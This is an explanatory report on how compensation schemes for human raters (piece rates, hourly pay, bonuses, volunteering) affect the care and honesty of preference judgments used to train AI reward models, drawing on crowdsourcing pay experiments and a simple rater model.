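# Paying for careful judgment: how compensation affects the quality and honesty of preference data

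## What a buyer of judgments pays for

Preference data are records of which option a person judged better, usually from side-by-side comparisons. Developers use them to train AI systems and to rank one system against another, and they pay people to produce much of the data. Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether ibuprofen is safe to take with lisinopril, a common blood-pressure drug. Answer A is long, friendly and neatly laid out, but contains no warning. Answer B is three plain sentences, one of which warns that the combination can harm the kidneys. A rater (the person who gives the judgment, whether a crowd worker, a contractor, a volunteer or an ordinary user) can pick the better-looking answer in ten seconds or check the claims for ten minutes. If the fee is one dollar either way, a rater earns up to $360 an hour by judging quickly and $6 an hour by checking.

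The buyer, meaning the researcher or company that pays for judgments and uses them, receives a click on A or B whether or not the rater judged carefully. The rest of this report is about whether payment can get raters to judge carefully, and whether they will report their judgments honestly.

In June 2026, 149 practising US physicians did a very similar task for *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026). They compared pairs of AI answers to clinical questions from their own specialties, and those who completed the evaluation were compensated. The median submission time was 127 seconds, to read two answers and rate them on five dimensions, including accuracy. The researchers excluded 18 ratings that took less than ten seconds. They also found that each of the four AI systems came out ahead on accuracy in the comparisons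 where its answer was the longer one. Longer answers may simply contain more correct material, so this does not prove haste, but it would also be expected if some physicians were judging answers by their appearance.

### From a click to a trained model

The details of collection vary. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes an early system at the AI company Anthropic. Raters talked with a model, saw two possible responses at each turn, and chose the more helpful and honest one. They could also mark how strongly they preferred it, but the researchers dropped the weakest preferences and, for the rest, recorded only which response the rater chose. At OpenAI, for *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), contractors ranked four to nine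 responses at once, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per prompt.

Human judgments are expensive. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts the cost of a human comparison at $2 to $5 and that of an AI judge at about a tenth as much. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert gives about $500,000 as an example of a smaller contract with a data vendor. He also notes that, as of 2026, no open model had been released with fully open human preference data and the methods behind it. Outsiders therefore seldom learn what buyers paid for or how they paid for it.

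Most developers use the pairs to train a reward model, a program that takes a question and an answer and produces a single score. The usual link between scores and choices is a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

Here a and b are the scores of the two answers. Equal scores give A a probability of 0.5, a one-point lead gives it 0.73, and a two-point lead gives it 0.88. Training adjusts the scores until the formula assigns high probability to the choices raters made. The developer then trains the chatbot to produce answers that score well. Ouyang and colleagues followed these steps to make InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following version of its GPT-3 model. Some developers skip the reward model and train the chatbot directly on the pairs.

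The formula doesn't depend on how a rater arrived at the choice, so the ten-second click counts as much as the ten-minute check. Some kinds of quick click do more damage than others. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models a rater who treats some comparisons carefully and flips a coin for the rest. Suppose nine in ten careful raters would choose the ibuprofen answer with the warning. If raters take care over only half the comparisons, that answer wins 70% of the time, and its learned lead shrinks from 2.2 points to about 0.85. It still leads, and more data will make the lead more certain.

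Raters who judge answers by appearance are a worse problem, because they tend to make the same mistake. If the careless half of the judgments in the example came from a glance instead of a coin flip, and nine in ten glances favoured the better-looking answer without the warning, the two answers would win equally often. The reward model would then give safe and dangerous advice the same score, and more data of the same kind would not correct it.

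A common filter makes this worse. The pipeline in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* has three raters judge each pair and discards pairs with less than 70% agreement, which includes every two-to-one split. A pair is therefore discarded if only one rater checks the drug interaction and disagrees with the other two, but it stays in the data with the wrong answer ranked first if none of them checks.

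There is some direct evidence that raters judge responses by appearance. Bai and colleagues gave their raters written instructions to fact-check specific claims and be suspicious of web links, but did not expect them to do much checking. They found that the raters often preferred responses with links that did not work. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns in general terms that a labeler may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong.

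### Time, effort, accuracy and honesty

A buyer might want several things from a rater that are easy to confuse. Time is how long the rater takes between opening a comparison and clicking an answer. Effort is the mental work the rater puts into the judgment, which the buyer cannot observe directly. A rater who opens the ibuprofen comparison, makes lunch, and returns nine minutes later to click on the longer answer has used a lot of time and almost no effort. A kidney specialist, however, might notice the missing warning in eight seconds, and a ten-second cutoff like the one Feng and colleagues used would discard that judgment.

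Accuracy is agreement with a known correct answer, where one exists. Effort does not guarantee it. A rater may spend the full ten minutes, rely on an outdated leaflet, and choose the dangerous answer in good faith. Often there is no correct answer, as when raters judge which of two condolence letters is kinder. Liu and colleagues note that preference annotation typically has no true label, because different raters may legitimately prefer different things. Agreement rates are therefore hard to interpret. Ouyang and colleagues' raters agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, while Bai and colleagues found only about 63% agreement between their crowd workers and Anthropic's researchers. In either case, the disagreement could come from carelessness, differences in taste, or both.

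Honesty means reporting what one concluded, whether or not the conclusion is accurate. The rater with the outdated leaflet was honest. Another rater might conclude that the answer without the warning is better, but guess that most other raters will choose the one with it, and choose that one because the buyer pays for agreement. The buyer gets a correct label, but it is insincere, and the same rater will supply an incorrect one when the majority is wrong.

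A reflective judgment is one that a person gives after weighing reasons or checking facts, as opposed to a first impression. In *Predicting Slow Judgments*, the research organisation Ought similarly distinguished quick judgments from slow ones, using the example of a politician's claim to have cut the size of a state government. Anyone can guess at once whether the claim is true, but confidence takes research, and a single slow judgment could require five hours. Some aspects of an answer call for more reflection than others. In *Assessing Large Language Models on Climate Information* (2023), raters generally took longer to judge qualities such as accuracy and completeness than to judge style and clarity, even though they judged style and clarity first, when the answers were still new to them.

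No particular number of seconds marks the boundary. In *CLR-voyance* (2026), a study of AI answers about hospital patients, raters' median decision times ranged from 13 to 55 seconds. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), just choosing between two long answers to a deliberately difficult query took about seven minutes.

### Forms of pay

A piece rate is a fixed sum for each task completed, however long it takes. Raters in *Evaluating the role of 'Constitutions' for learning from AI feedback* (2024) received £2.75 for comparing conversations between patients and an AI, which took 13 minutes on average. That is about £12.70 an hour, and anyone who finished in half that time earned twice as much per hour. The temptation to rush grows when the sum is small. *A Survey of NLP-Related Crowdsourcing HITs* (2021) describes workers who spend less time on the instructions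 or the task to make up for low pay.

Time-based pay is proportional to the minutes or hours recorded. Many of the legal experts in *JudgmentBench* (2026) earned between $100 and $150 an hour for comparing and scoring legal work, while others took part through their law firms' pro bono programmes for no extra pay. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* counted 3,988 open roles with a stated hourly rate on 4 December 2026. Many data workers earn far less than these legal experts did. AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* found a median wage of $15 an hour among the 160 data workers it surveyed in the United States.

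Buyers and contractors who pay raters by the hour can also set a target time for each task, so an hourly wage does not by itself give a rater time to think. More than half of the surveyed workers who had such a target felt that it was often too short for accurate work. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (casilli.fr, 2025) cites the account a rater of Google's AI models gave in the *Guardian*. Her timer for each task fell from 30 minutes to 15, and in that time she had to read, fact-check and rate around 500 words per response. Hourly pay with a tight timer is probably closer to a piece rate than its name suggests.

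A performance bonus is extra pay that depends on a measure of the quality of the work. In one arm of the experiment in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (2015), workers received $0.50 for saying whether the pictures in each of twenty pairs were identical, and another dollar if they got 80% right. The researchers could offer this bonus because they knew every answer. A buyer who doesn't know every answer can mix in gold questions, which are tasks whose answers the buyer does know, and base the bonus on those.

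Some buyers pay nothing and instead collect preferences from people who are using a chatbot for their own purposes. *Users as Annotators* (2025) studies such preferences. In its model, attentive users tend to favour the stronger of two systems, while casual users may be equally likely to choose either.

When pay does not depend on care, raters are tempted to satisfice, which means giving an answer just good enough to be accepted, with little thought. What counts as good enough depends on the buyer's checks. If raters learn that a buyer discards answers given in under ten seconds, they can spend eleven. Economists call the underlying problem moral hazard, which arises when someone is paid for effort that the buyer cannot observe and gains by making less of it. Liu and colleagues, who design contracts for raters, describe annotation as this kind of problem because the company cannot see quality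 directly and the rater has to make the effort to produce it. They do not assume bad intentions, and they point out that tiredness and lack of expertise also lead to poor labels. Better incentives might help with tiredness, but they will not give a rater expertise in a subject such as pharmacology.

Moral hazard differs with the form of pay. Raters paid by the task gain by hurrying, while those paid by the hour gain by working slowly, which can look the same as careful thought in the buyer's time records. Raters paid a bonus gain by doing well on whatever the buyer measures, which may or may not be good judgment.

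### The argument for paying for reflection

The obvious way for a buyer to get the ten-minute judgment is to pay more, or to pay for the ten minutes. This relies on a chain of assumptions that buyers rarely state. No author has put the argument in the form reconstructed below.

1. Better pay makes raters take more care.
2. Paying for time buys thought and not delay.
3. Recorded time shows thought.
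4. More thought gives better judgments.
5. The buyer can recognise and reward good judgment.
6. Raters report what they conclude.
7. The people whom money attracts speak for those whose preferences are wanted.

Premises 2 and 3 are separate claims about time. Hourly pay might lead raters to think harder on average (premise 2) even if the buyer could not tell from recorded times which raters had done so (premise 3). Conversely, long recorded times might be a reliable sign of thought when raters have no reason to pad them, but stop being one once raters are paid for their time.

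Premise 4, that more thought gives better judgments, may be safe for the drug interaction but is less clear for matters of taste. On those, a rater may have only a constructed preference, one that forms while answering and is influenced by wording and context. Lambert's *Lecture 8* lists among the weak points of the whole method that preferences drift during and after labeling and depend on framing. Some answers may reflect no preference at all, and then it is hard to say what extra thinking would improve.

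Gold questions make it easy to recognise good judgment (premise 5), which is otherwise difficult. One substitute is to measure self-consistency, which is how often a rater gives the same answer when shown the same comparison again. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days and favoured the same side in 68% of them. That is a small sample, and a rater can be consistent without judging well, for example by always picking the longer answer. Another substitute is peer prediction, a family of payment rules that score a rater's report against other raters' reports. A rule that simply rewards agreement encourages the insincere click described above, so an attempt to secure premise 5 can undermine honest reporting (premise 6).

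Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged limits on whose preferences their data represent (premise 7). About 40 contractors did the labeling, and the researchers wrote that the resulting model follows the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly those labelers and the researchers themselves, rather than "human values" in any broader sense.

Few buyers need every premise. A buyer who pays bonuses on gold questions needs neither premise about time, because it doesn't matter how long raters think if their answers are good. This buyer can also let raters decide where more thought would help. But this approach depends almost entirely on recognising good judgment, and there is no gold question for the letters of condolence. A buyer who cannot tell good judgments from bad ones might instead pay by the hour, disregard time spent as evidence, and trust that raters will use the paid time to think and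 that thinking will improve their answers.

Who the pay attracts matters a great deal for questions of tone, manners or politics, but hardly matters for the ibuprofen question, provided the raters are competent, because the drug's effect on the kidneys does not depend on who does the rating. A buyer could even get careful work without relying on better pay, by finding people who take care for other reasons, as the pro bono lawyers perhaps did.

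Honest reporting is the hardest thing for a buyer to give up. An insincere answer does no harm when the buyer can check it independently, but a buyer who could check every comparison would not need raters.

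## Whether higher pay makes raters take more care

Suppose the buyer of the ibuprofen comparison doubles the fee from one dollar to two and changes nothing else. There are still no gold questions or bonuses, and the buyer pays whichever answer the rater clicks. If premise 1 holds for the amount of pay alone, more raters should check the drug interaction. Researchers have mostly tested this idea on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace where anyone can post small tasks at a set price and workers choose among them. In most of these experiments, higher pay did not noticeably improve the work.

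### More work, but not better work

The best-known test is *Financial Incentives and the "Performance of Crowds"* (2009), by Mason and Watts, two researchers at Yahoo. In one experiment, workers put shuffled traffic-camera images, taken two seconds apart, back in order. Watts said in a lecture covered by The Penn Gazette that this is quite difficult when traffic is moving slowly. Each worker was in one of three pay grades without knowing it. In the other experiment, workers searched for words in a jumble of letters. They received a fixed sum for each completed task and could choose to do more. Both tasks have correct answers, so Mason and Watts could measure accuracy directly.

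Workers on higher rates completed more tasks, but their work was no more accurate. The money bought quantity.

Yin, Chen and Sun (2013), in *The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets*, find this unsurprising. A worker paid a fixed fee per task gains more by doing the least the buyer will accept and moving on than by spending longer on each task. A higher fee does not change that. If the fee rose from one dollar per comparison to two, a rater who spent ten seconds on each would earn $720 an hour, while one who spent ten minutes checking each would earn $12. Rushing would still pay sixty times as much, and a rater who stopped to check one pair of answers would forgo $118 in earnings instead of $59.

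Buyers on Mechanical Turk can refuse to pay for poor work, which complicates the picture. Andersen and Lau (2018), in *Pay Rates and Subject Performance in Social Science Experiments*, quote an observation from *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* that workers may treat even a flat fee as if it depended on quality, because they fear rejection. Some simple arithmetic shows when that fear could make the size of the fee matter. Let w be the fee, t the time a hasty answer takes, T the time a careful one takes, and p the chance that the buyer rejects a hasty answer. If there is always another task waiting, care pays better per hour only when

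w / T > (1 − p) × w / t

When workers can move straight on to another task, a higher fee gives them no more reason to take care, because it raises the hourly earnings from hasty and careful work in the same proportion. If a hasty answer takes ten seconds and a careful one takes ten minutes, the buyer would have to reject more than 98% of hasty answers before careful work earned more, whether the fee was one dollar or fifty. The fee does matter if there is only one task to do, such as a single survey. A careful answer then earns more on average than a hasty one, by the fee times the chance that a hasty answer is rejected. A worker who sees a 10% risk of rejection and would want 50 cents for the extra effort has reason to take care once the fee passes $5, but no fee is high enough for a worker who expects no check.

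Mason and Watts offered a different explanation, based on a survey of workers after the task. At every pay level, workers thought they should have been paid more, and those who had been paid more named higher figures. Mason and Watts attributed this to anchoring, the tendency to base an estimate on the first number one sees. A worker who is offered more concludes that the task is worth more, and so feels no better paid than someone who is offered less. Higher pay would then fail to increase effort if, as one theory in labour economics holds, people put in less effort when they think their pay is unfair. The survey is consistent with this explanation, but it doesn't show that workers' sense of fair pay kept accuracy from rising.

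Yin and colleagues tested anchoring more directly. They examined whether workers respond to the size of a performance bonus itself or to how it compares with the first bonus they saw. Each worker did two tasks of the same kind in a row, either clicking a moving target button for three minutes or spotting five differences between two pictures. When both tasks carried the same bonus, its size (4 or 32 cents) had no detectable effect. Changing the bonus between tasks did have an effect. From the first pair of pictures to the second, workers whose bonus rose from 4 to 32 cents increased their time by about a minute and a half and the number of differences they found by 0.3, relative to workers who stayed at 4 cents. Workers whose bonus fell from 32 cents to 4 did worse by about three-quarters of a difference than those who stayed at 32.

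These results suggest that a raise might improve work where a high starting rate does not, and that a cut could seriously harm it. However, workers did the two tasks back to back, so the experiment cannot show how long the effect of a raise lasts. Yin and colleagues also excluded roughly a fifth of the workers they recruited because those workers could not say afterwards how the two bonuses compared.

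Mason and Watts got better work for less money by changing the pay scheme instead of the amount. They compared a piece rate with a quota, under which workers are paid only for finishing a whole set. In a word puzzle, a worker paid for each word can find the easy ones and leave when the next is no longer worth the time. A quota might help because an unfinished puzzle earns nothing, which gives the worker a reason to look for the last hard word. This works only if the buyer can tell that a word is missing. A rater could meet a quota of fifty preference comparisons by clicking fifty times without checking anything.

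### Judgments without an answer key

Andersen and Lau's main experiment resembles preference rating more than the image and word tasks do, because a vote for a political candidate has no correct answer. They offered Mechanical Turk workers $2, $4, $6 or $8 to take part in a simulated election campaign that could last an hour. The 364 participants opened items of information about the candidates, voted in a primary and a general election, and answered questions about their choices. Andersen and Lau compared the pay groups on how long they spent, how much they read, whether they passed attention checks, and how confident they were in their votes.

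Only two of these measures differed significantly with pay, and neither difference looks much like a sign of greater care. Workers paid $8 opened the most items in the primary, about 43 on average, but those paid $6 opened the fewest, about 32. Better-paid workers were also less confident in one of their votes. More reflection could cause such doubt, but they had not spent longer reading. Andersen and Lau made dozens of comparisons and expected a few to be significant by chance. Their other experiment, a four-minute survey with a larger sample, showed no consistent pattern either.

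One result in the expected direction came from the primary, when the $2 group passed two of the attention checks at rates of 88% and 86%, while everyone in the better-paid groups passed both. The differences were not statistically significant, and they had disappeared by the general election, when Andersen and Lau expected tired workers to be most sensitive to poor pay. The percentages probably come from a small number of people, since gaps that wide across the full groups would have been significant.

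Buhrmester, Kwang and Gosling (2011), in *Amazon's mechanical turk*, had concluded more confidently that realistic rates of pay do not affect data quality. The rates in that study ran from 4 cents to $6 an hour, and nearly three-quarters of participants earned $1.20 an hour or less, according to Ritchey, Jimenez-Gomez and Podlesnik (2023) in *Effects of pay rate and instructions on attrition in crowdsourcing research*. The study measured quality by the reliability of personality questionnaires, meaning how consistently a person answered related questions. Random clicking lowers reliability, but answering from quick first impressions may not, so the finding is little evidence about whether pay affects reflective judgment.

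### Fair pay and very low pay

If anchoring is why higher pay fails, pay should work better when it actually makes workers feel fairly treated. Ye, You and Robert (2017) examined this in *When Does More Money Work?* They offered 152 American workers on Mechanical Turk either $0.40 or $1.00 for an estimated eight minutes' work, or roughly $3 and $7.50 an hour. At the time, workers typically regarded $6 an hour as fair. One task was to click a target button as often as possible in two minutes. The other tested attention with a screen that appeared to ask for a preference but instructed workers to ignore the options and click the title.

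The higher fee made workers feel more fairly paid, raising their average rating from 2.9 to 3.6 on a five-point scale, but it had no significant direct effect on either task. Ye and colleagues did find an indirect effect on button-clicking, because workers who felt more fairly paid clicked more.

This is weaker support for higher pay than it may seem. In the statistical model, the improved sense of fairness accounts for a gain of about four clicks, but everything else about the higher fee accounts for a loss of about eight. Overall, the better-paid group made slightly fewer clicks. Workers also answered the fairness questions after the tasks, and one question asked whether their performance justified the payment. People who knew they had clicked quickly may have been more inclined to agree, so good performance may have partly produced the sense of fairness.

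Ye and colleagues chose the two tasks because researchers expect pay to help only where effort makes a difference. *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* found this pattern for bonuses, which improved work on some tasks and not others. Whether effort matters explains less about the effect of flat pay. Effort matters in button-clicking, yet a higher fee did not produce more clicks. Effort also matters in the ibuprofen comparison, at least for a rater who can understand the reference page, but a higher fee helps only if it gives that rater a reason to look it up.

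Very low starting pay might also explain why some experiments find an effect. *The Relationship Between Motivation, Monetary Compensation, and Data Quality* (Litman, Robinson and Rosenzweig, 2015) covers workers in the United States and India. Ritchey and colleagues summarise two studies comparing the two countries. Raising pay to $10 an hour, from a minimum of $4 in one study and 20 cents in the other, improved the data from participants in India but not from those in the United States.

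The low starting rate cannot be the whole explanation, because 20 cents an hour is very low for an American too. Perhaps the same raise was worth more in India, where a dollar buys more, or perhaps the Indian participants' data had more room to improve. The result doesn't show that people in India simply care more about money. In *Motivating effect of monetary over psychological incentives is stronger in WEIRD cultures*, Medvedev, Davenport and colleagues compared how hard people in six countries worked for money and for psychological reasons such as competing with others or helping them. Money had a larger advantage in the United States and the United Kingdom than in China, India or Mexico. But they were comparing kinds of motivation, and a person who responds weakly to money in general can still respond to a raise from very low pay.

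Raising pay that is already high might even make raters' work worse. Kosinski, Bachrach and colleagues (2012) gave Mechanical Turk workers a standard IQ questionnaire at different rates of pay and found that performance suffered when pay was too low or too high. If preference raters behave the same way, an experiment with only two rates could miss the effect entirely by testing one rate below the best one and one above it.

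### Who comes back

Pay has a much clearer effect on whether people finish. Auer, Behrend and colleagues (2021), in *Pay for performance, satisfaction and retention in longitudinal crowdsourced research*, hired 359 American workers on Mechanical Turk for a half-hour questionnaire and invited them to repeat it some weeks later. The first round paid 50 cents, $1 or $2. The second paid the same amount, twice as much or four times as much, and workers knew both figures from the start. Of those offered 50 cents each time, 18% came back, compared with 70% of those offered $2 and then $8. A promised raise seems to have increased the return rate as much as a high starting rate did. Half of the workers offered 50 cents and then $2 returned, compared with 45% of those offered $2 both times, though each of these groups had only 40 people.

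Ritchey and colleagues found a similar effect at higher rates on Prolific, a platform for academic research that sets a minimum rate of pay. They randomly assigned 225 people to advertised rates of $7.25 or $14.50 an hour for two short learning games and a later survey. Half the participants at each rate received extra instructions, which described the tasks and asked them to promise to finish. At the lower rate, 44% dropped out without the extra instructions and 36% with them. At the higher rate, about 23% dropped out either way. Most dropouts left during the first part, even though nobody would be paid until they had completed both parts. Ritchey and colleagues also cite an experiment by Crump and colleagues in which a quarter of participants dropped out when the total pay was $0.75, but 11% did when they could earn up to $4.50.

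A buyer who wants the same raters to return, for example to measure their self-consistency, therefore has a good reason to pay more. But when raters drop out, it is also harder to tell whether pay affects care. For example, two groups of 100 raters might each have 60 careful people and 40 careless ones. If everyone in the better-paid group stays, 60% of its raters are careful. If 20 careless and 6 careful raters leave the other group, 54 of the remaining 74, or 73%, are careful. Low pay would then appear to improve the work, although no individual had changed. If the careful raters left instead, low pay would appear to do more harm than it did.

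Pay can also affect who chooses a task, because workers on Mechanical Turk can see the fee beforehand. Andersen and Lau found no significant demographic differences between their pay groups, but they worried that experienced workers might tend to choose better-paid tasks, which they had no way to measure.

Auer and colleagues compared each person's answers to the same personality questions in two rounds of their experiment, which is much like measuring self-consistency. Answers matched more closely among people who had earned more in the first round. The researchers write that pay had no such effect on a test of cognitive ability, but their table shows a significant effect there as well. Better-paid workers may have answered more carefully, but the comparison includes only the 151 people who returned for the second round, and pay strongly influenced who returned. One of the nine groups had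 only seven people left. Auer and colleagues concluded that they had no convincing evidence that pay affected the quality of the data.

Ritchey and colleagues lean toward the opposite conclusion, on evidence that is no stronger. Among the 160 people who completed the games, those with higher hourly earnings scored slightly better. The correlation was 0.16, which accounts for less than 3% of the variation in scores, and it was not significant within any of the four groups. Because the fee was fixed, hourly earnings also depended on how fast a person worked. Comparing scores directly at the two advertised rates would be a clearer test.

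### What a null result can rule out

Ye and colleagues found no clear effect of higher pay on either task, but their estimate for the button task is more informative. The difference between the pay groups on that task was −3.6 clicks, with a standard error of 5.3. The 95% confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, runs from about −14 to +7 clicks. Workers averaged 147 clicks, so this is fairly good evidence that the higher fee did not raise output by more than about 5%. On the attention task, the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.63 to 3.78, where 1 would mean no difference. That range includes both no effect and a large improvement, so the experiment may have been too small to detect a useful effect on attention.

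Most of these samples were too small to detect a modest improvement reliably. Suppose higher pay raised the share of comparisons that raters judge carefully from 50% to 60%. If each rater judged one comparison and the researcher could tell which judgments were careful, the experiment would need about 390 raters at each rate of pay to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. Ye and colleagues had about 76 at each rate, Andersen and Lau had at most 99 in the campaign study, and Auer and colleagues had about 120 at each starting rate. Fewer raters would be needed if each judged many comparisons, but real experiments have to rely on imperfect signs of care, which raises the number.

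An improvement of that size would be useful to a buyer. In the coin-flip version of the ibuprofen example, it would raise the safe answer's share of the votes from 70% to 74% and its learned lead from about 0.85 points to 1.05. But it might not justify doubling the fee, because the same budget would then buy half as many comparisons.

The choice of measure can also hide an effect. Workers in Auer and colleagues' experiment passed an average of 4.5 out of five attention checks in the first round, which left little room to improve. The researchers detected no effect of pay on these scores using a Poisson regression, a method for counts that assumes much more variation than the scores had and so tends to miss small effects. A simple correlation in the same paper shows that workers paid $2 passed slightly more checks than the others. The correlation is only 0.16, and the workers had seen the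 fee before signing up, but it is a reason not to treat the experiment as proof that pay makes no difference.

Andersen and Lau think pay largely does not influence how people behave on Mechanical Turk, but they write that it may have effects their two studies did not identify. The evidence as a whole similarly suggests that higher flat pay is unlikely to produce a large improvement among American workers on short online tasks, though a small one remains possible.

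### Old evidence and today's raters

Much of this evidence comes from a workforce that has since been replaced. Ritchey and colleagues cite an estimate that half of Mechanical Turk's workers leave every 12 to 18 months. At that rate, fewer than one in 200 of the workers available to Mason and Watts in 2009 would still have been there in 2021, when Ritchey and colleagues collected the most recent data described here.

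Workers' motives and expectations changed too. Auer and colleagues note that American workers in Litman and colleagues' study rated money as their main reason for taking part, contrary to what Buhrmester and colleagues had found four years earlier. The hourly rate that workers considered fair rose from $6 to slightly more than the federal minimum wage of $7.25. Prolific raised its own minimum from $6.50 an hour in 2021 to $8 in June 2022, so researchers could not repeat the lowest-paid experiments there. Someone who took part for amusement in 2009 might have worked as carefully for one cent as for ten, but a buyer can infer little from that about a person who now does such work for a living.

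The tested rates also cover only part of the range that buyers pay. Ritchey and colleagues' better-paid groups averaged about $16 an hour, close to the median wage that AWU-CWA and TechEquity found among American data workers but far below what many of the legal experts in *JudgmentBench* earned. Such experts may have a reputation to protect or hope for another contract. Higher pay gives them more to lose if the buyer is dissatisfied, which could make them more careful. An experiment with anonymous workers on a single short task would not detect this effect.

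## What happens when raters are paid for their time

A flat fee of any size rewards finishing early, but a buyer can remove that reward by paying for time. Suppose the buyer of the ibuprofen comparison pays each rater for a ten-minute slot and shows one pair of answers in it. A rater who clicks after ten seconds gains nothing, because the next pair doesn't appear until the slot ends. The rater could spend the rest of the slot looking up the drug interaction or doing nothing. Premise 2 is that raters paid for their time will use it to think about the answers rather than just wait for the slot to end.

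### A model of thinking and idling

A small model with invented numbers illustrates the choice. A rater who doesn't think at all is right half the time. After t minutes of thought, the chance of being right is

accuracy = 1 − 0.5 × e^(−t/2)

One minute of thought raises accuracy from 0.5 to about 0.70, a second minute raises it to about 0.82, and each further minute helps less. The rater values full accuracy at 40 cents, perhaps out of conscience or because the buyer pays a bonus for it. The rater would give up 3 cents to avoid a minute of thinking, which is tiring, and 1 cent to avoid a minute of idling, which is dull. Under a piece rate, the rater can use a minute saved on this comparison for the next one, where it is worth 5 cents.

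After t minutes, further thought is worth 10 × e^(−t/2) cents a minute to the rater, which starts at 10 cents and declines. Under a piece rate, thinking costs 8 cents a minute, 3 in effort and 5 in lost earnings. The rater therefore stops after about 0.45 minutes, when the value of further thought has fallen to 8 cents, and has an accuracy of 0.6. In the paid slot, the rater has no next task to start early, so a minute of thought replaces a minute of idling and costs only 2 cents more. The rater thinks for about 3.2 minutes, reaches an accuracy of 0.9, and idles for the remaining 6.8 minutes.

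If the slot pays w cents a minute, the rater's total gain in cents is

10w + 40 × accuracy − 3t − 1 × (10 − t)

The rater collects 10w whatever t is, so the wage doesn't affect the choice between thinking and idling. Raising a piece rate could even lower accuracy. If fees rose on every available task, so that a saved minute was worth more than 7 cents, thinking would cost over 10 cents a minute and this rater would stop doing it. The experiments on higher flat fees found no such decline, which may mean that most workers are less calculating than the rater in the model.

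Raters also differ in how much they care about being right:

| Value the rater puts on full accuracy | Piece rate | Ten-minute paid slot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 cents | no thought, accuracy 0.50 | no thought, accuracy 0.50 |
| 20 cents | no thought, accuracy 0.50 | 1.8 minutes, accuracy 0.80 |
| 40 cents | 0.45 minutes, accuracy 0.60 | 3.2 minutes, accuracy 0.90 |
| 80 cents | 1.8 minutes, accuracy 0.80 | 4.6 minutes, accuracy 0.95 |

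Time-based pay reduces the earnings raters lose by taking time to think, but it does not give a reason to think to those who lack one. A rater who puts no value on accuracy and is paid for ten minutes will idle for all ten.

Paying for ten minutes to get 3.2 minutes of thought could still cost less than buying many hasty judgments. If raters made their mistakes independently, a buyer would need about 40 judgments with an accuracy of 0.6 for the majority to be right nine times in ten, and those would take 18 minutes of raters' time. If raters tended to make the same mistake, no number of hasty judgments would make the majority that reliable.

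The model also assumes that a rater has no better use for the time in the slot. If the rater can do other paid work in a second window, each minute is worth 5 cents again, and the rater goes back to thinking for 0.45 minutes but is still paid for all ten.

### Paying by the task, the box and the minute

Mao, Kamar and colleagues (2013), in *Volunteering vs. Work for Pay*, tested this premise fairly directly in an experiment. They borrowed a task from Planet Hunters, a project in which volunteers search for planets around distant stars. A planet that passes in front of its star blocks a little of the light. Participants look at a graph of the star's brightness over about 35 days and draw a box around any dip that a planet might have caused. The Planet Hunters team had added simulated dips at known positions to some graphs, so Mao and colleagues could check the boxes against them.

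The researchers randomly assigned 356 Mechanical Turk workers to be paid by the box, the minute, or the graph. Pay did not depend on accuracy in any group. After a pilot, the researchers adjusted the rates to make hourly earnings similar. Workers paid by the box or the minute earned $4.80 an hour, and those paid by the graph earned $5.58.

| Pay | Seconds per graph | Boxes per graph | Boxes that were right | Dips found | Time inactive |
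|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.31 cents per graph | 21 | 1.38 | 66.0% | 45.4% | 9.7% |
| 1.97 cents per box | 28 | 1.90 | 63.5% | 48.5% | 10.1% |
| 8 cents per minute | 35 | 1.35 | 71.3% | 49.7% | 14.9% |
| None (volunteers) | about 50 | 1.25 | 65.6% | 51.8% | not comparable |

Workers paid by the minute spent 62% longer on each graph than those paid by the graph, and most of the extra time seems to have been work. Mao and colleagues counted workers as inactive when they took no action for at least 30 seconds. By that measure, roughly 3 of the 13 extra seconds per graph were idle. The other 10 may include shorter pauses, but the measure would also count a worker as inactive for studying a graph for half a minute without touching the mouse.

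The improvement in quality was modest for the price. Each graph cost the buyer about 4.6 cents when workers were paid for their time and 3.3 cents when they were paid a piece rate. For 40% more money, the share of correct boxes rose by five percentage points and the share of dips found rose by four.

The size of the effect on speed is also uncertain. In the pilot, workers paid the same 8 cents a minute spent only 27 seconds on each graph, compared with 25 seconds for those paid by the graph. The piece rates were higher in the pilot, and workers were comparing their earnings on discussion forums, so the two rounds are not exact repeats. Still, the gap grew from 10% to 62% between rounds, so it is a poor guide to what another buyer should expect.

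Workers who were paid for each dip they boxed on a graph drew about 40% more boxes than the other paid workers, and a larger share of their boxes were wrong. Mao and colleagues suggest that such workers are not necessarily dishonest, because someone who gains from finding a dip may come to see one in an ambiguous graph. A buyer who paid preference raters for each error they flagged could likewise expect more flags, with a larger share of them wrong.

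On the hardest graphs, workers paid by the graph missed more dips than anyone else. Volunteers and workers paid by the box found the most, although those paid by the box also had a financial reason to mark doubtful cases. The volunteers found more dips overall than any paid group, but they included committed amateur astronomers, so the experiment can't separate the effect of not being paid from the effect of liking astronomy. Their time per graph is also hard to compare because they used a different interface that had extra questions.

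Workers who were paid for their time still had reasons to make an effort. When Mao and colleagues asked workers in the experiment why they had stopped, many said they were unsure whether their work was good enough. Some feared that the buyer would reject it and damage their record on the platform, while others wanted to provide good data. In the model, the 40 cents stands for motives like these. The experiment also ended a worker's session after three minutes of inactivity, so nobody could earn much by leaving the room.

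### Piece rates on top of paid time

If people paid for their time idle a lot, paying them extra for output should make them produce much more. Fest, Kvaløy and colleagues (2019), in *Motivation and incentives in an online labor market*, offered 2,700 experienced American workers on Mechanical Turk $2 for ten minutes of typing. The workers copied fragments of Latin, each about 50 characters long, from pictures of text in a historic typeface. Some earned only the $2, while others also earned either one cent or five cents per fragment.

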